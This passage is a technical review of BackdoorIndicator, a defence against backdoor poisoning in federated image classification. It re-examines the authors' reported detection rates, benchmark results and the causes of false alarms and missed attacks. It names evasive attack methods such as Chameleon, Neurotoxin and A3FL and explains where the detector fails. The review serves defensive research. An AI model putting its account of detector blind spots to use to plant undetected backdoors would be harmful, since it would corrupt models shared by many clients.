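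Even this would require an enclave that can see individual updates, which some newer designs do not allow. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a Google system that combines an enclave with cryptography so that one client's data never appear unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the enclave. Their reason is that researchers regularly find ways to extract information from enclaves. The system collects statistics about how well on-device models work and does not train models, but if federated training adopted the same principle, no part of the server could run BackdoorIndicator's test on a single client.

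Gascón and Raykova also note that earlier secure aggregation protocols were not widely used because devices had to stay online through several rounds of messages. So in some federated systems the server can still inspect each update, but easier protocols may make such systems rarer. TrojanDam, the follow-up by Dai and colleagues, would be less affected by this change because its server does not have to identify malicious clients.

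## How the detector is evaluated and what its authors found

Li and Dai tested BackdoorIndicator in simulated federated training on image classification. They highlight a true positive rate of 99.2% with a false positive rate of 15.0%, the best result on both measures among the 48 attack settings they compared.

### The test protocol

Each simulation has 100 clients, and the server picks ten of them per round. In the main tests, Li and Dai trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2. They repeated some of these tests on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, with other values of α, and with two other image networks, ResNet34 and VGG16.

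In most tests, one of the ten clients in each round is malicious. It starts in round 400, 800 or 1,200, which represent early, middle and late training. It then takes part in every round, usually for 250 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 100 on the other datasets. Without a defence, main-task accuracy averaged 81%, 85% and 87% for the three starting points.

The attacker plants a backdoor with one of four triggers: a small pixel pattern, a noise pattern blended into the whole image, a natural feature (the striped walls), or membership in a group of rare images (an "edge case"). The attacker also uses one of four training methods: ordinary training, PGD, which limits how far the weights move, or Neurotoxin or Chameleon, which are designed to make backdoors last longer. With three starting rounds, this makes 48 settings.

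Li and Dai compared the detector with five passive methods: Multi-Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold, DeepSight and RFLBAT. DeepSight checks for signs that a client trained on unusually uniform data. RFLBAT compresses the updates to a few dimensions and removes outliers there. FoolsGold gives suspicious clients less weight in the average instead of rejecting them, so Li and Dai counted a client as flagged if its weight fell below 0.5.

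One row of the main comparison reappears in a later table under a malicious learning rate of 0.025, so the main comparison apparently used that rate, which is half the honest clients' rate. Multi-Krum and FLAME are both weak when the malicious client's learning rate is low, so the main comparison tests them under unfavorable conditions.

Li and Dai also assume an attacker in every round, which makes the test demanding. If the server drew its ten clients at random, a single malicious client among 100 would take part in only one round in ten. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks that involve several clients, point out that a model's exposure depends on which malicious updates reach the server, not on the share of clients the attacker controls. By that standard, Li and Dai's model is heavily exposed. But having an attacker in every round also makes the detector's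 alarms look more reliable than they would be if attackers were rare.

### What the measures show and hide

The TPR counts every malicious update equally. With 250 malicious updates, a TPR of 99.2% means that the detector missed two, but it doesn't measure how much harm those two did. In the natural-feature test with ordinary training from round 400, the detector missed about 28% of malicious updates, but the backdoor never worked. In a pixel-pattern test at α = 0.9 with a malicious learning rate of 0.055, it missed only about 10%, but the backdoor worked 56.2% of the time.

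A TPR also means little without the FPR, since a detector that flagged clients at random would have the same value for both. In that natural-feature test, FoolsGold flagged 49.2% of the malicious updates and 47.9% of the honest ones, which is barely better than random flagging.

The FPR can mislead in the same way, because a detector that flags nobody has an FPR of zero. DeepSight and RFLBAT never exceeded an FPR of 15.1% in the 48 settings, but they never detected more than 10.4% of malicious updates. The FPR also doesn't show which honest clients the server rejects. At an FPR of 15.0%, the server rejects on average 1.35 of the nine honest clients per round. The model loses little if these are different clients each time, but if the server keeps rejecting the same few, their data may hardly reach the model.

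Li and Dai measure attack success when the attacker stops. Lian and colleagues distinguish exposure, the attack's success while poisoning continues, from persistence, its success after a number of rounds with only honest updates. Twelve of the 19 attack studies they reviewed report no such rounds. Li and Dai's tables don't include them either, so we can't tell how quickly the backdoors that got past the detector would have faded.

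In many of these tests, attack success also stays above zero even when no backdoor is working. When FLAME flagged every malicious update, attack success was still about 10% on EMNIST and 0.9% on CIFAR-100. This is probably because some test images belong to the target class, and even a clean model labels them as that class. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, so a pixel-pattern result near 10% there probably means that no backdoor is working. Lian and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding images of the target class from the measure.

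### One attacker on CIFAR-10

Across the 48 settings, BackdoorIndicator's TPR ranged from 16.8% to 99.2%. The table shows averages over the 16 attacks for each starting round, calculated from the individual results.

| Attack starts in round | TPR | FPR | Attack success | Attack success, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63.6% | 28.8% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| 800 | 73.6% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 63.4% |
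| 1,200 | 80.0% | 20.8% | 13.4% | 72.5% |

The average TPR over all 48 is 72.4%, and the average FPR is 24.1%. This is well short of the highlighted result, but attack success still falls from an average of 63.5% to about 15% and never exceeds 34.2%.

The detector improves as training goes on. Li and Dai attribute the falling FPR to honest updates becoming smaller and more alike. They say early attacks achieve little, even when the detector misses many of them, because a model far from convergence still changes a lot and honest updates are more likely to conflict with the backdoor. In one Neurotoxin test from round 400, for example, the detector caught only 44.0% of malicious updates, but attack success was 26.1%, against 78.9% without a defence.

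In the highlighted setting, a pixel-pattern backdoor with ordinary training from round 1,200, the detector reduced attack success from 78.3% to 15.5%. FoolsGold was the next best at detecting this attack, with a true positive rate of 71.2% and a false positive rate of 51.7%, and attack success under it was 44.9%.

The two lowest true positive rates come from Chameleon attacks that began in round 400. Against the natural-feature backdoor, the detector flagged 16.8% of malicious updates and 24.6% of honest ones, which is worse than random flagging. Against the edge-case backdoor, the rates were 28.0% and 27.5%.

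Li and Dai write that their method has the highest TPR and the lowest attack success in every setting of this comparison. The first half of the claim is true for all 48. The second half is false for three attacks, all from round 400:

| Attack | BackdoorIndicator | FoolsGold | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, pixel pattern | 23.3% | 10.3% | 48.8% |
| Neurotoxin, pixel pattern | 32.7% | 27.8% | 59.6% |
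| Chameleon, natural feature | 19.6% | 10.2% | 20.6% |

FoolsGold detected fewer malicious updates than BackdoorIndicator in all three cases. Attack success may be lower under FoolsGold because it can reduce a client's weight without removing the client entirely. A malicious client with a weight of 0.6 counts as undetected but has less influence than a client with full weight.

### Other datasets, client mixes and networks

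The detector performed better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-100, its true positive rate was between 77% and 100%, its false positive rate was between 15.8% and 23.9%, and the attack success rate was at most 10.4%. None of the passive methods detected more than 13% of malicious updates on this dataset.

On EMNIST, the detector caught 92% to 100% of malicious updates across the four training methods and kept attack success at about 10%. But it also rejected 32.4% to 36.8% of honest updates, or about three of the nine honest clients in each round.

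Li and Dai then varied α and the malicious learning rate together, using a pixel-pattern backdoor and ordinary training. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at the lowest and highest learning rates, with FLAME for comparison.

| α | Malicious learning rate | BackdoorIndicator TPR | BackdoorIndicator FPR | Attack success | FLAME TPR | Attack success with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 98.0% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
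| 0.2 | 0.055 | 97.6% | 21.2% | 9.6% | 100.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 99.2% | 9.9% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 87.2% | 21.2% | 26.3% | 99.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 100.0% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 89.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.055 | 89.6% | 18.6% | 56.2% | 54.4% | 90.6% |

At the low learning rate, BackdoorIndicator stops the backdoor and FLAME is ineffective. At the high rate, FLAME has the higher TPR at α = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The last row shows the highest attack success against BackdoorIndicator in any of these tests. BackdoorIndicator missed about 26 of the 250 malicious updates there, compared with six in the second row, and those 26 were enough to plant a backdoor that usually worked.

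The other datasets show the same pattern. On CIFAR-100 with a malicious rate of 0.05, FLAME detected every malicious update at all three values of α, while BackdoorIndicator detected 85% to 88%. On EMNIST at α = 0.2 and the same malicious rate, FLAME had a higher TPR than BackdoorIndicator (100% vs. 97.0%) and a lower FPR (33.8% vs. 41.5%). Li and Dai's statement that their method performs best in all the supplementary tests is therefore wrong.

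BackdoorIndicator's main advantage in these tests is its consistency. Its TPR was at least 85% in every combination of dataset, α and learning rate, while FLAME's ranged from 0% to 100%. A server can't choose the attacker's learning rate, so a method that works reasonably well at every rate is more useful than one that is perfect at some rates but fails at others.

FLAME and BackdoorIndicator fail under different conditions, which makes combining them attractive. Li and Dai suggest replacing FLAME's clustering step with their detector but don't test this. A server could instead run both and reject any client that either one flags, but it would then have the false alarms of both. In the second row of the table, FLAME's FPR was 33.6% and BackdoorIndicator's was 21.2%. If their false positives were independent, the server would reject about 48% of honest updates.

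The choice of network affects false alarms more than detection. For the highlighted attack, the results were:

| Network | TPR | FPR | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| ResNet34 | 91.9% | 38.0% | 14.3% |
| VGG16 | 95.3% | 10.5% | 13.6% |

A server that moved from ResNet18 to the deeper ResNet34 would reject more than twice as many honest clients. It might then need a different suspicion threshold, but choosing one is hard without knowing which clients are honest.

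These rejections barely affected main-task accuracy, which averaged 84.2% with the detector and 84.5% without any defence over the 48 CIFAR-10 settings. In individual settings the two differed by up to 3.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. So a CIFAR-10 model can apparently lose about a quarter of its honest updates without much loss of overall accuracy. Clients with unusual data could still lose accuracy without much change in the overall figure, because their data has few of the features typical of the test images.

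### Several malicious clients per round

Li and Dai also ran tests in which two, four or six of the ten clients in each round were malicious. Two of these tests used attacks designed for groups of malicious clients. In DBA, each client plants only part of the trigger, and 3DFed disguises the malicious updates in several ways. Among the competing defenses, FoolsGold performed best in these tests.

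| Attack | Malicious clients | BackdoorIndicator TPR / FPR | Attack success | FoolsGold TPR / FPR | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 of 10 | 97.2% / 23.5% | 10.6% | 99.7% / 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary training | 4 of 10 | 95.8% / 14.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% / 36.1% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary training | 6 of 10 | 93.8% / 19.4% | 6.1% | 100.0% / 30.3% | 9.5% |
| DBA | 4 of 10 | 98.6% / 21.1% | 4.8% | 99.7% / 35.8% | 7.8% |
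| 3DFed | 2 of 10 | 98.3% / 20.3% | 6.7% | 99.1% / 42.1% | 9.2% |

FoolsGold has the higher TPR in all five tests and the lower attack success in two. It was built for this situation, in which several clients share a goal and therefore send similar updates. BackdoorIndicator detects nearly as many malicious updates and rejects far fewer honest ones. Both methods keep attack success so low that the differences in it hardly matter.

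FLAME detected none of the malicious updates in the three tests with ordinary training. The share of honest clients it rejected rose from 49.0% with two malicious clients to 77.8% with six. FLAME keeps the largest cluster of updates, and six similar malicious updates can form that cluster.

Each test ended after 360 malicious updates, so it lasted 180 rounds with two attackers and 60 with six. Six attackers still had more influence in each round than two.

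### What a flag is worth

A server that has just flagged a client wants to know how likely it is that the client is malicious. Neither the TPR nor the FPR answers this alone. The relevant measure is *precision*, the share of flagged updates that are malicious. If an average round contains m malicious and b honest updates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m \cdot \text{TPR}}{m \cdot \text{TPR} + b \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

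With the default settings, five repeated runs gave an average TPR of 95.6% and an average FPR of 22.4%. If these rates stay the same, precision depends entirely on how common attackers are:

| Malicious updates per round of ten | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.74 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 2.02 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.22 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 0% |

The second row matches Li and Dai's main protocol, with one attacker in every round. Even there, about two of every three flagged clients are honest. In the third row, one of 100 clients is malicious and the server draws ten at random each round. Over 1,000 rounds, the detector flags the malicious client in about 96 of its roughly 100 appearances and honest clients in about 2,218 of their 9,900, so only about 4% of the flags are correct.

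Improving the TPR barely raises precision when attackers are rare. In the third row, a perfect TPR would raise precision from 4.1% to 4.3%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 7.9%.

The harm from low precision depends on what the server does with flagged updates. BackdoorIndicator only rejects them for that round, so the main harm is the loss of honest data, along with slightly more influence for any malicious update that gets through. When 22.4% of honest updates are rejected, one accepted malicious update counts for 12.5% of the average instead of 10%.

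If false alarms fell on honest clients at random, banning clients after one flag would remove about 92% of the honest ones within ten rounds. Counting flags over many rounds would work better, because in ten rounds a malicious client would collect nine or ten flags and a typical honest one two or three. But this also assumes random false alarms. If the detector tends to flag the same honest clients every time, their records would look like an attacker's. Li and Dai report only totals, so their results don't show which of the two happens.

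### How much the results vary between runs

The main comparison has no error margins. Of BackdoorIndicator's 48 true positive rates, 44 are exact multiples of 0.4 percentage points, the smallest possible change in a single run with 250 malicious updates. Averages over several runs would mostly not be exact multiples, so each setting was probably run only once.

In repeated tests of the detector's settings, the standard deviation of the TPR ranged from 1.4 to 10.7 points, and that of the FPR from 1.4 to 8.6. Chance explains some of this variation. If a detector catches each of the 100 malicious updates in a run independently with a probability of 95.6%, its TPR will have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The measured value at the default settings was 3.7. In the noisiest case, with 200 indicator images, it was 10.7, while chance alone would give about 3. The runs therefore also differ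 in something that affects the whole run, perhaps how the images were divided among the clients.

The highlighted result looks somewhat lucky compared with the repeated runs. Those runs also used ordinary training from round 1,200, apparently with the same backdoor, and gave a TPR of 95.6 ± 3.7% and an FPR of 22.4 ± 3.6%. The highlighted TPR of 99.2% is about one standard deviation above the average, and the highlighted FPR of 15.0% is about two below. Different attack lengths, 250 rounds versus 100, may explain part of the gap. Still, the averages from the repeated runs are the better figures to quote for this attack.

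Noise of this size doesn't change the main conclusion about passive methods. FLAME detected at most 5.2% of malicious updates in the 48 settings, and no plausible error margin would explain the gap between it and the detector. The detector's lead over FoolsGold is less certain in four settings, where it is under ten points. In one of them, the TPRs are 44.0% and 42.0%.

### BackFed's tests

*BackFed* includes BackdoorIndicator among the defences it tests, and its protocol covers some questions that Li and Dai left open. The attacker controls 10% of clients, and the server draws clients at random, so the number of malicious clients varies from round to round. The benchmark reports precision and recall (the TPR) for rounds with at least one malicious client. It reports the FPR separately for rounds with none, which is the normal case when nobody is attacking the server.

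The CIFAR-10 tests use 100 clients, ten per round, at α = 0.5. Attack success is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | Attack success | Attack success, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 58.2% |
| Pattern divided among clients | 13.7% | 100.0% | 2.1% | 37.8% |
| Edge case | 13.6% | 99.2% | 24.4% | 46.6% |
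| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 12.9% | 93.5% | 17.2% | 96.9% |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 13.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

BackdoorIndicator seems to have flagged nearly every client in these tests, so its high recall in four of the five rows means little. Ten of the 100 clients are malicious, and a round of ten clients that includes at least one malicious client includes 1.5 on average. A detector that flagged all ten clients in each of these rounds would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%. BackdoorIndicator's precision is slightly lower than that in every row.

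This also explains the first row, where the backdoor works better with the detector than without it. The precision and recall there imply that the server rejected at least about 90% of honest updates but only two-thirds of malicious ones, so the malicious updates that got through had few honest updates to dilute them.

In attack-free rounds, *BackFed* measured a false positive rate (FPR) of 99.1% for BackdoorIndicator. Main-task accuracy was 61.3% with BackdoorIndicator and between 70.7% and 74.1% with the other five detectors. The benchmark lists these figures with its results on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer, but they fit its CIFAR-10 results much better. On FEMNIST, the detector's recall was between 24.0% and 42.7%, so it missed more than half of the malicious clients. Its precision was between 19.5% and 29.5%, which together with the recall implies an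 FPR of only about 12%.

The last row of the table is a poor test of any detector. According to *BackFed*, optimised triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, because they exploit features the model learned from ordinary data. A detector can't prevent this by rejecting malicious updates. *BackFed* also states in its text that both optimised attacks bring the attack success rate back up to 60–100% even against BackdoorIndicator, but its own table shows 17.2% for A3FL.

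In *BackFed*, Multi-Krum is the best detector on CIFAR-10, with precision and recall above 80%. However, it receives the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not have.

The FPR of 99.1% is far above Li and Dai's results, which never exceeded 41.4% in the main comparison, so there may be an error in the benchmark's version of the detector. *BackFed* warns that its implementations may contain mistakes. The set-up also differs in ways that could matter. Each client has at most 500 images, and the defence runs for 300 attack-free rounds before the attack begins. For defences with a server learning rate, the benchmark sets that rate to 0.1, so only a tenth of the clients' average change reaches the global model. If this applied to BackdoorIndicator, honest clients could have removed very little of the planted task from one round to the next.

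A later version of *BackFed*, from 2026, reports that several popular methods perform worse under standardised settings than their original papers claimed. The most useful next test of BackdoorIndicator would be to run Li and Dai's own code for several hundred rounds with no attacker.

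## Why honest clients are flagged

In Li and Dai's own tests with the default 800 indicator images, BackdoorIndicator rejected between 6.6% and 41.5% of honest updates. When attackers are rare, these false alarms make up most of the flags. Honest clients should get low scores because ordinary training is supposed to erase the planted task. One cause of the false alarms is that a model can get a perfect score without retaining any of that task.

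### How a favourite class produces a high score

Networks often put most unfamiliar images into the same class or the same few classes. Li and colleagues call this tendency *OOD prediction bias*.

An honest client's model can trigger the alarm in the same way as a very strong backdoor. If the model assigns label 3 to every indicator image, its accuracy is 100% for label 3 and 0% for every other label, so the detector rejects the client.

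A weaker bias can have the same effect if the model still remembers part of the task. Let m be the share of images whose labels the model remembers, and b the share of the remaining images that it assigns to its favourite class. Its accuracy for that class is then

$$\alpha = m + (1-m)\,b$$

If the model remembers 60% of the indicator images (m) and its bias gives 90% of the forgotten ones the right label (b), its accuracy on them is 96%, which is enough to trigger the alarm on CIFAR-10. Without the bias, the model would spread the forgotten images evenly across the ten classes, so b would be 10% and the accuracy only 64%.

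Taking the maximum over all labels makes the problem much worse. If the attacker's target were known to be class 0, the server could check label 0 alone, and an honest model biased towards class 3 would not be flagged. Because the target is unknown, the server checks every label, and a bias towards any class can get a model flagged. If honest models' biases were spread evenly over ten classes, checking all ten labels would flag ten times as many of these models as checking one. A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because a model that assigns every input to one class scores 100%.

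### Why networks have favourite classes

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied how a network's predictions change as its inputs become less like its training data. Across eight image and text datasets, the predictions usually moved towards a constant. For a classifier, this constant is close to the proportions of labels in the training data, which is the best prediction a model can make without seeing the input.

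They found that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, because these inputs match the patterns that the weights respond to less well. The effect is easy to see in a network's last layer, which gives class c the score

$$s_c(z) = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

z and w_c are again the image's feature vector and the class's weight vector, and b_c does not depend on the image. If z is close to zero, only b_c matters, so the model always predicts the class with the largest b_c.

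This suggests why clients with uneven data might trigger false alarms. Suppose 60% of a client's photographs show dogs. If its model falls back on this label mix, it gives "dog" a probability of about 60% for every handwritten letter. The model isn't very confident, but the detector counts only the most probable class, so every letter counts as a dog. Li and colleagues describe the bias as assigning unfamiliar images to a class with high confidence, whereas Kang and colleagues found that confidence usually falls, but this difference doesn't affect the detector's count.

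Kang and colleagues did not study federated learning, though. A client trains the shared model only briefly, so the model may move only part of the way towards that client's label mix. Networks also don't always fall back on a constant output. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses cases in which outputs become increasingly extreme instead. It attributes constant outputs to features such as normalisation layers, high-dimensional inputs and outputs that must be probabilities. Image classifiers like ResNet18 have all of these.

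A network can be biased toward one class even when its training data are balanced. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, but a network trained on it in *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) labelled nearly all random-noise images "bird". Networks with different starting weights and designs did the same. This may be because the backgrounds of the bird photographs resemble noise, but the study did not test this.

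### High scores when the server plants nothing

Li and colleagues looked for this bias in BackdoorIndicator's scores. They trained a CIFAR-10 model at α = 0.3, with handwritten characters from EMNIST as the indicator images and one malicious client targeting class 0. They compared the usual procedure with a control in which the server planted nothing but still tested the returned models on the characters.

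In the control, some honest clients' models scored near or above 95% accuracy on certain labels. The server never planted the indicator task, so these scores can't come from the models retaining it. The obvious candidate for the cause is OOD prediction bias. If the malicious client's updates reached the global model, honest clients would also have started from a backdoored model, but that could explain high scores only for class 0.

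In this control, the malicious client's model sent the characters to its target class, so a backdoor can also produce the alarm signal without preserving a planted task. This casts doubt on the idea, suggested by the coexistence effect, that BackdoorIndicator mainly measures whether a model retains the planted task. It seems to measure at least partly whether a model puts unfamiliar images into one class, which both a backdoor and ordinary training can cause.

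Li and Dai found that the detector works about as well with 10 planting iterations as with 200, which fits this interpretation, but 10 iterations may still be enough to plant a useful task. Measuring how much planting contributes would require comparing the detector's TPR and FPR with and without it. Li and Dai report no run without planting, and Li and colleagues describe the scores in their control but give no detection rates for it.

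Looking at all ten accuracies would solve only part of the problem. A model that remembers the task does well on most labels, while a model with a strong bias does well on one. The server could use this difference to recognise honest clients whose models have forgotten too little, but not to distinguish an honest client with a biased model from a malicious one, because a backdoor can produce the same pattern.

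### How planting can increase the bias

Planting the indicator task did not remove the bias. In some cases, honest clients' models had high accuracy on even more labels than in the control.

Li and colleagues measured the bias as the standard deviation of the class probabilities, which shows how unevenly a model's predictions for the indicator images are spread among the classes. With ten classes, this is 0 if the predictions are spread evenly, 0.2 if two classes get half each, and 0.3 if one class gets everything. Across the 100 clients, the bias was larger and varied more when the server planted the task. Honest clients with more biased models were also flagged more often.

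This correlation is further evidence that memory isn't the main cause of the false alarms. The indicator labels are evenly distributed, so a model that remembered all of them would make evenly distributed predictions and have a bias close to zero. The detector would certainly flag such a model, so if memory caused most false alarms, the flagged clients should have had little bias. This argument assumes that Li and colleagues averaged the predictions over all the images before taking the standard deviation, as their description suggests.

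Li and colleagues also followed one client over several rounds. Its model's favourite class stayed the same in the control but changed from round to round when the server planted the task.

They think random labels are the likely reason, because the model learns no consistent rule for the region of feature space where letters lie. If the server also draws new labels in each round, it pulls that region towards different classes each time. Li and Dai's pseudocode doesn't specify whether the server does this.

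Coward, their own method, uses fixed labels. The bias was lower with Coward than with BackdoorIndicator, and lower even than with no planting. But Coward also adds a trigger to some of the images and by default plants its task in 5 iterations instead of 200, so the labels may not be the only reason for the improvement. Running BackdoorIndicator with fixed labels and no other changes would be a better test.

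A server that keeps records might be able to use the changing favourite classes to tell honest clients from malicious ones. If a malicious client always has the same target class, the detector should report the same class each time it flags that client. An honest client whose favourite class changed at random would get the same class twice in a row only about one time in ten. Neither paper tests this idea, and it would fail for honest clients whose favourite class is stable.

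### Which indicator images cause the fewest false alarms

Both papers tested different indicator images with CIFAR-10 as the main task. Li and Dai used α = 0.2 and averaged five runs, while Li and colleagues used α = 0.9 by default.

| Indicator images | FPR, Li and Dai | FPR, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of 300,000 random natural images | 19.0% ± 1.4 | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4% ± 3.6 | 14.2% |
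| EMNIST | 32.3% ± 1.7 | 24.0% |
| Random noise | 41.3% ± 8.6 | 57.4% |

In both papers, false alarms become more common as the images become less like CIFAR-10 photographs. A server that used random noise would reject about twice as many honest clients as one that used natural photographs. Li and Dai write that detection is "rather insensitive" to the source of the images and that even random noise suffices. This is true of the TPR, which stayed between 90.0% and 95.8% in their tests, but not of the false alarm rate.

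Noise probably does worst because a network responds to all noise images in much the same way. In *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026), a CIFAR-10 model classified all noise images as birds, deer or frogs, but spread CIFAR-100 images more evenly across the classes. That study tested a training method that uses noise images, which may have affected the result. Still, the network that labelled nearly all noise "bird" behaved similarly.

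Li and colleagues tested two other main tasks. With EMNIST as the main task, the FPR was 57.8% with CIFAR-10 images, 58.7% with CIFAR-100 images and 73.5% with noise. With CIFAR-100 as the main task, it was 44.6% with CIFAR-10 images and 60.0% with noise. It was only 34.0% with EMNIST characters, even though they look far less like the main task than CIFAR-10 photographs do. This exception may be due to chance, because what appears to be the same setting gave 47.0% in another of their tests.

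*MARS* provides a third set of results, for a CIFAR-10 model at α = 0.9. BackdoorIndicator's FPR was 0% or 0.63% with two of the attacks. With the 3DFed attack, it was 17.5% with CIFAR-100 images and 53.75% with photographs of traffic signs. These percentages suggest that each test covered only 160 honest updates, or ten rounds, so they are weak evidence of long-term false alarm rates. They do show that the original detector can have a very low FPR when other researchers run it.

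A server should therefore choose images that resemble the clients' data but show none of the same classes. To do this, it needs to know roughly what the clients' data look like. If it knows only that the clients have photographs, a large and varied collection of natural images is probably the safest choice.

### Why a hundred images are too few

Li and Dai also varied the number of indicator images for the CIFAR-10 task:

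| Indicator images | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.6% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 88.6% | 23.5% |
| 500 | 93.2% | 23.7% |
| 800 | 95.6% | 22.4% |
| 1,100 | 96.2% | 19.3% |

The high FPR with 100 images is partly due to chance. Suppose an honest client's model has a 70% chance of getting each image right and no favourite class. With ten images per label, it must get all ten right to reach 95%. The chance of this is about 2.8% for each label, but the detector checks ten labels, so the chance that at least one triggers the alarm is about 25%. With 20 images per label, 19 correct answers are enough, but the chance of a false alarm still falls to about 7%. With 80 images per label, it is practically zero.

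The false-positive rate hardly changes between 200 and 800 images and is still 19.3% with 1,100. Chance can't be the only cause, because false alarms would then almost disappear with 800 images. More images make each accuracy estimate more precise, but they don't prevent false alarms if the model really does put most images into one class.

### Uneven data and easy tasks

If uneven data cause the bias, the FPR should rise as α falls. The table shows both papers' results. Li and Dai's are averages over the malicious learning rates they tested.

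| Main task | Li and Dai, α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | Li and colleagues, α = 0.9 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.5% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 13.7% | 20.3% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| EMNIST | 23.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 57.8% | 52.7% | 45.6% |

Li and Dai's results fit this prediction for all three main tasks. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the FPR rises on CIFAR-10, falls on EMNIST, and shows no clear trend on CIFAR-100.

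Li and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, also found much higher rates overall. Their default indicator images for CIFAR-10 were EMNIST characters, while Li and Dai used CIFAR-100 images. This difference seems to explain the gap on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images at the same α of 0.9, their FPR was 14.2%, close to Li and Dai's average of 13.5%. EMNIST is still a fair choice for a test, since Li and Dai themselves suggest it as a source.

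Both papers used CIFAR-10 images for the other two tasks, EMNIST and CIFAR-100, so the choice of images doesn't explain the gaps there. At α = 0.9, the FPR on EMNIST was 23.3% in one paper and 57.8% in the other, and on CIFAR-100 it was 11.6% and 44.6%. The honest clients' learning rate may partly explain the gaps. Li and colleagues set it to 0.03, while Li and Dai used 0.05 in their CIFAR-10 example, and a lower rate erases less of the planted task.

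Memory may matter more on EMNIST than on CIFAR-10. In Li and colleagues' tests, the EMNIST model classified over 99% of ordinary characters correctly. Such a model has little left to learn, so honest training barely changes its weights, and much of the planted task can survive. Clients with very uneven data probably change the weights more and erase more of the task. This would explain why the FPR on EMNIST fell as the data became more uneven, but not why Li and Dai found the opposite.

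The FPR on CIFAR-10 also falls as training goes on. This may be because a few passes over uneven data distort a half-trained model more than a mature one, and so bias it more strongly towards the client's most common classes. That seems more likely than Li and Dai's explanation, that honest updates become smaller and more alike. Their explanation would suit a method that compares clients with each other, but in BackdoorIndicator smaller updates should erase less of the planted task, which would raise the FPR.

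### Honest clients that start from a backdoored model

A malicious client that escapes detection may also cause honest clients to be flagged later. If its backdoor reaches the global model, honest clients start the next round from a model that already classifies unfamiliar images as the target class.

Some of Li and Dai's results fit this explanation. At α = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor largely failed at the two lowest malicious learning rates, and the FPR was below 10%. At the two highest rates, the backdoor worked about half the time, and the FPR was about 19%. The honest clients' settings were the same in all four tests, so the backdoor in the shared model could well have caused the extra false alarms.

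Other tests show no such link. In one CIFAR-10 comparison by Li and colleagues, a Neurotoxin backdoor worked 79.1% of the time, with an FPR of 31.7%. A backdoor with ordinary training worked only 4.9% of the time, but the FPR was slightly higher, at 34.7%. In *MARS*, one backdoor worked about 72% of the time against BackdoorIndicator, with an FPR of 0.63%. A backdoored global model may therefore add to the false alarms in some settings, but it can't be their main cause.

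## Why some backdoors are missed

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, BackdoorIndicator missed between 0.8% and 83.2% of malicious updates, although in theory it should catch any backdoor, whatever its trigger. Li and Dai assume that triggered inputs, like the indicator images, are always out-of-distribution relative to the target class. Training on triggered inputs should therefore reinforce the planted association between the indicator images and that class.

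### Two ways the premise can fail

The last-layer calculation for two backdoors also applies to a backdoor and an indicator task. Suppose a malicious client takes one training step on a triggered image with features z_B and target class t. On an indicator image with features z_A, the score of class t then changes by

$$\Delta s_t(z_A) = \eta\,\bigl(1 - p_t(z_B)\bigr)\,(z_B \cdot z_A)$$

where p_t(z_B) is the probability that the model already gives to the target class for the triggered image. The backdoor refreshes the planted label only if both factors after the learning rate η are reasonably large.

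A backdoor may be missed because the network represents triggered inputs much like real examples of the target class. The method relies on triggered inputs being OOD, and in this case they are not OOD to the network. If the model already gives the target class a probability of 0.95, the first factor is 0.05. For an input that looks nothing like the target class and gets a probability of 0.05, the factor is 0.95, so the step is 19 times larger.

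The other possibility is *feature mismatch*, in which the triggered inputs are unusual but lie in a different part of feature space from the indicator images. The overlap z_B · z_A is then close to zero, so training on the backdoor hardly affects the planted task. The triggered inputs and the indicator images are both OOD, but this doesn't mean they resemble each other. A handwritten letter and a photograph of a car at night, for example, are both unlike birds but have little in common. Mismatches should be rare if most triggers share one region of feature space, as Li and colleagues suggest.

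Feature mismatch may explain why BackdoorIndicator is unreliable at detecting A3FL, an attack it should in theory catch. This explanation is inferred from uneven results, not from measuring where the features lie.

In both cases the planted task fades much as it would with an honest client, so counting missed updates can't show which of the two happened or whether something else was the cause.

### The trigger matters, and so does the training method

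The table shows the share of malicious updates that Li and Dai caught on CIFAR-10 when the attack began in round 1,200. The averages are calculated from their individual results.

| Trigger | Ordinary training | PGD | Neurotoxin | Chameleon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
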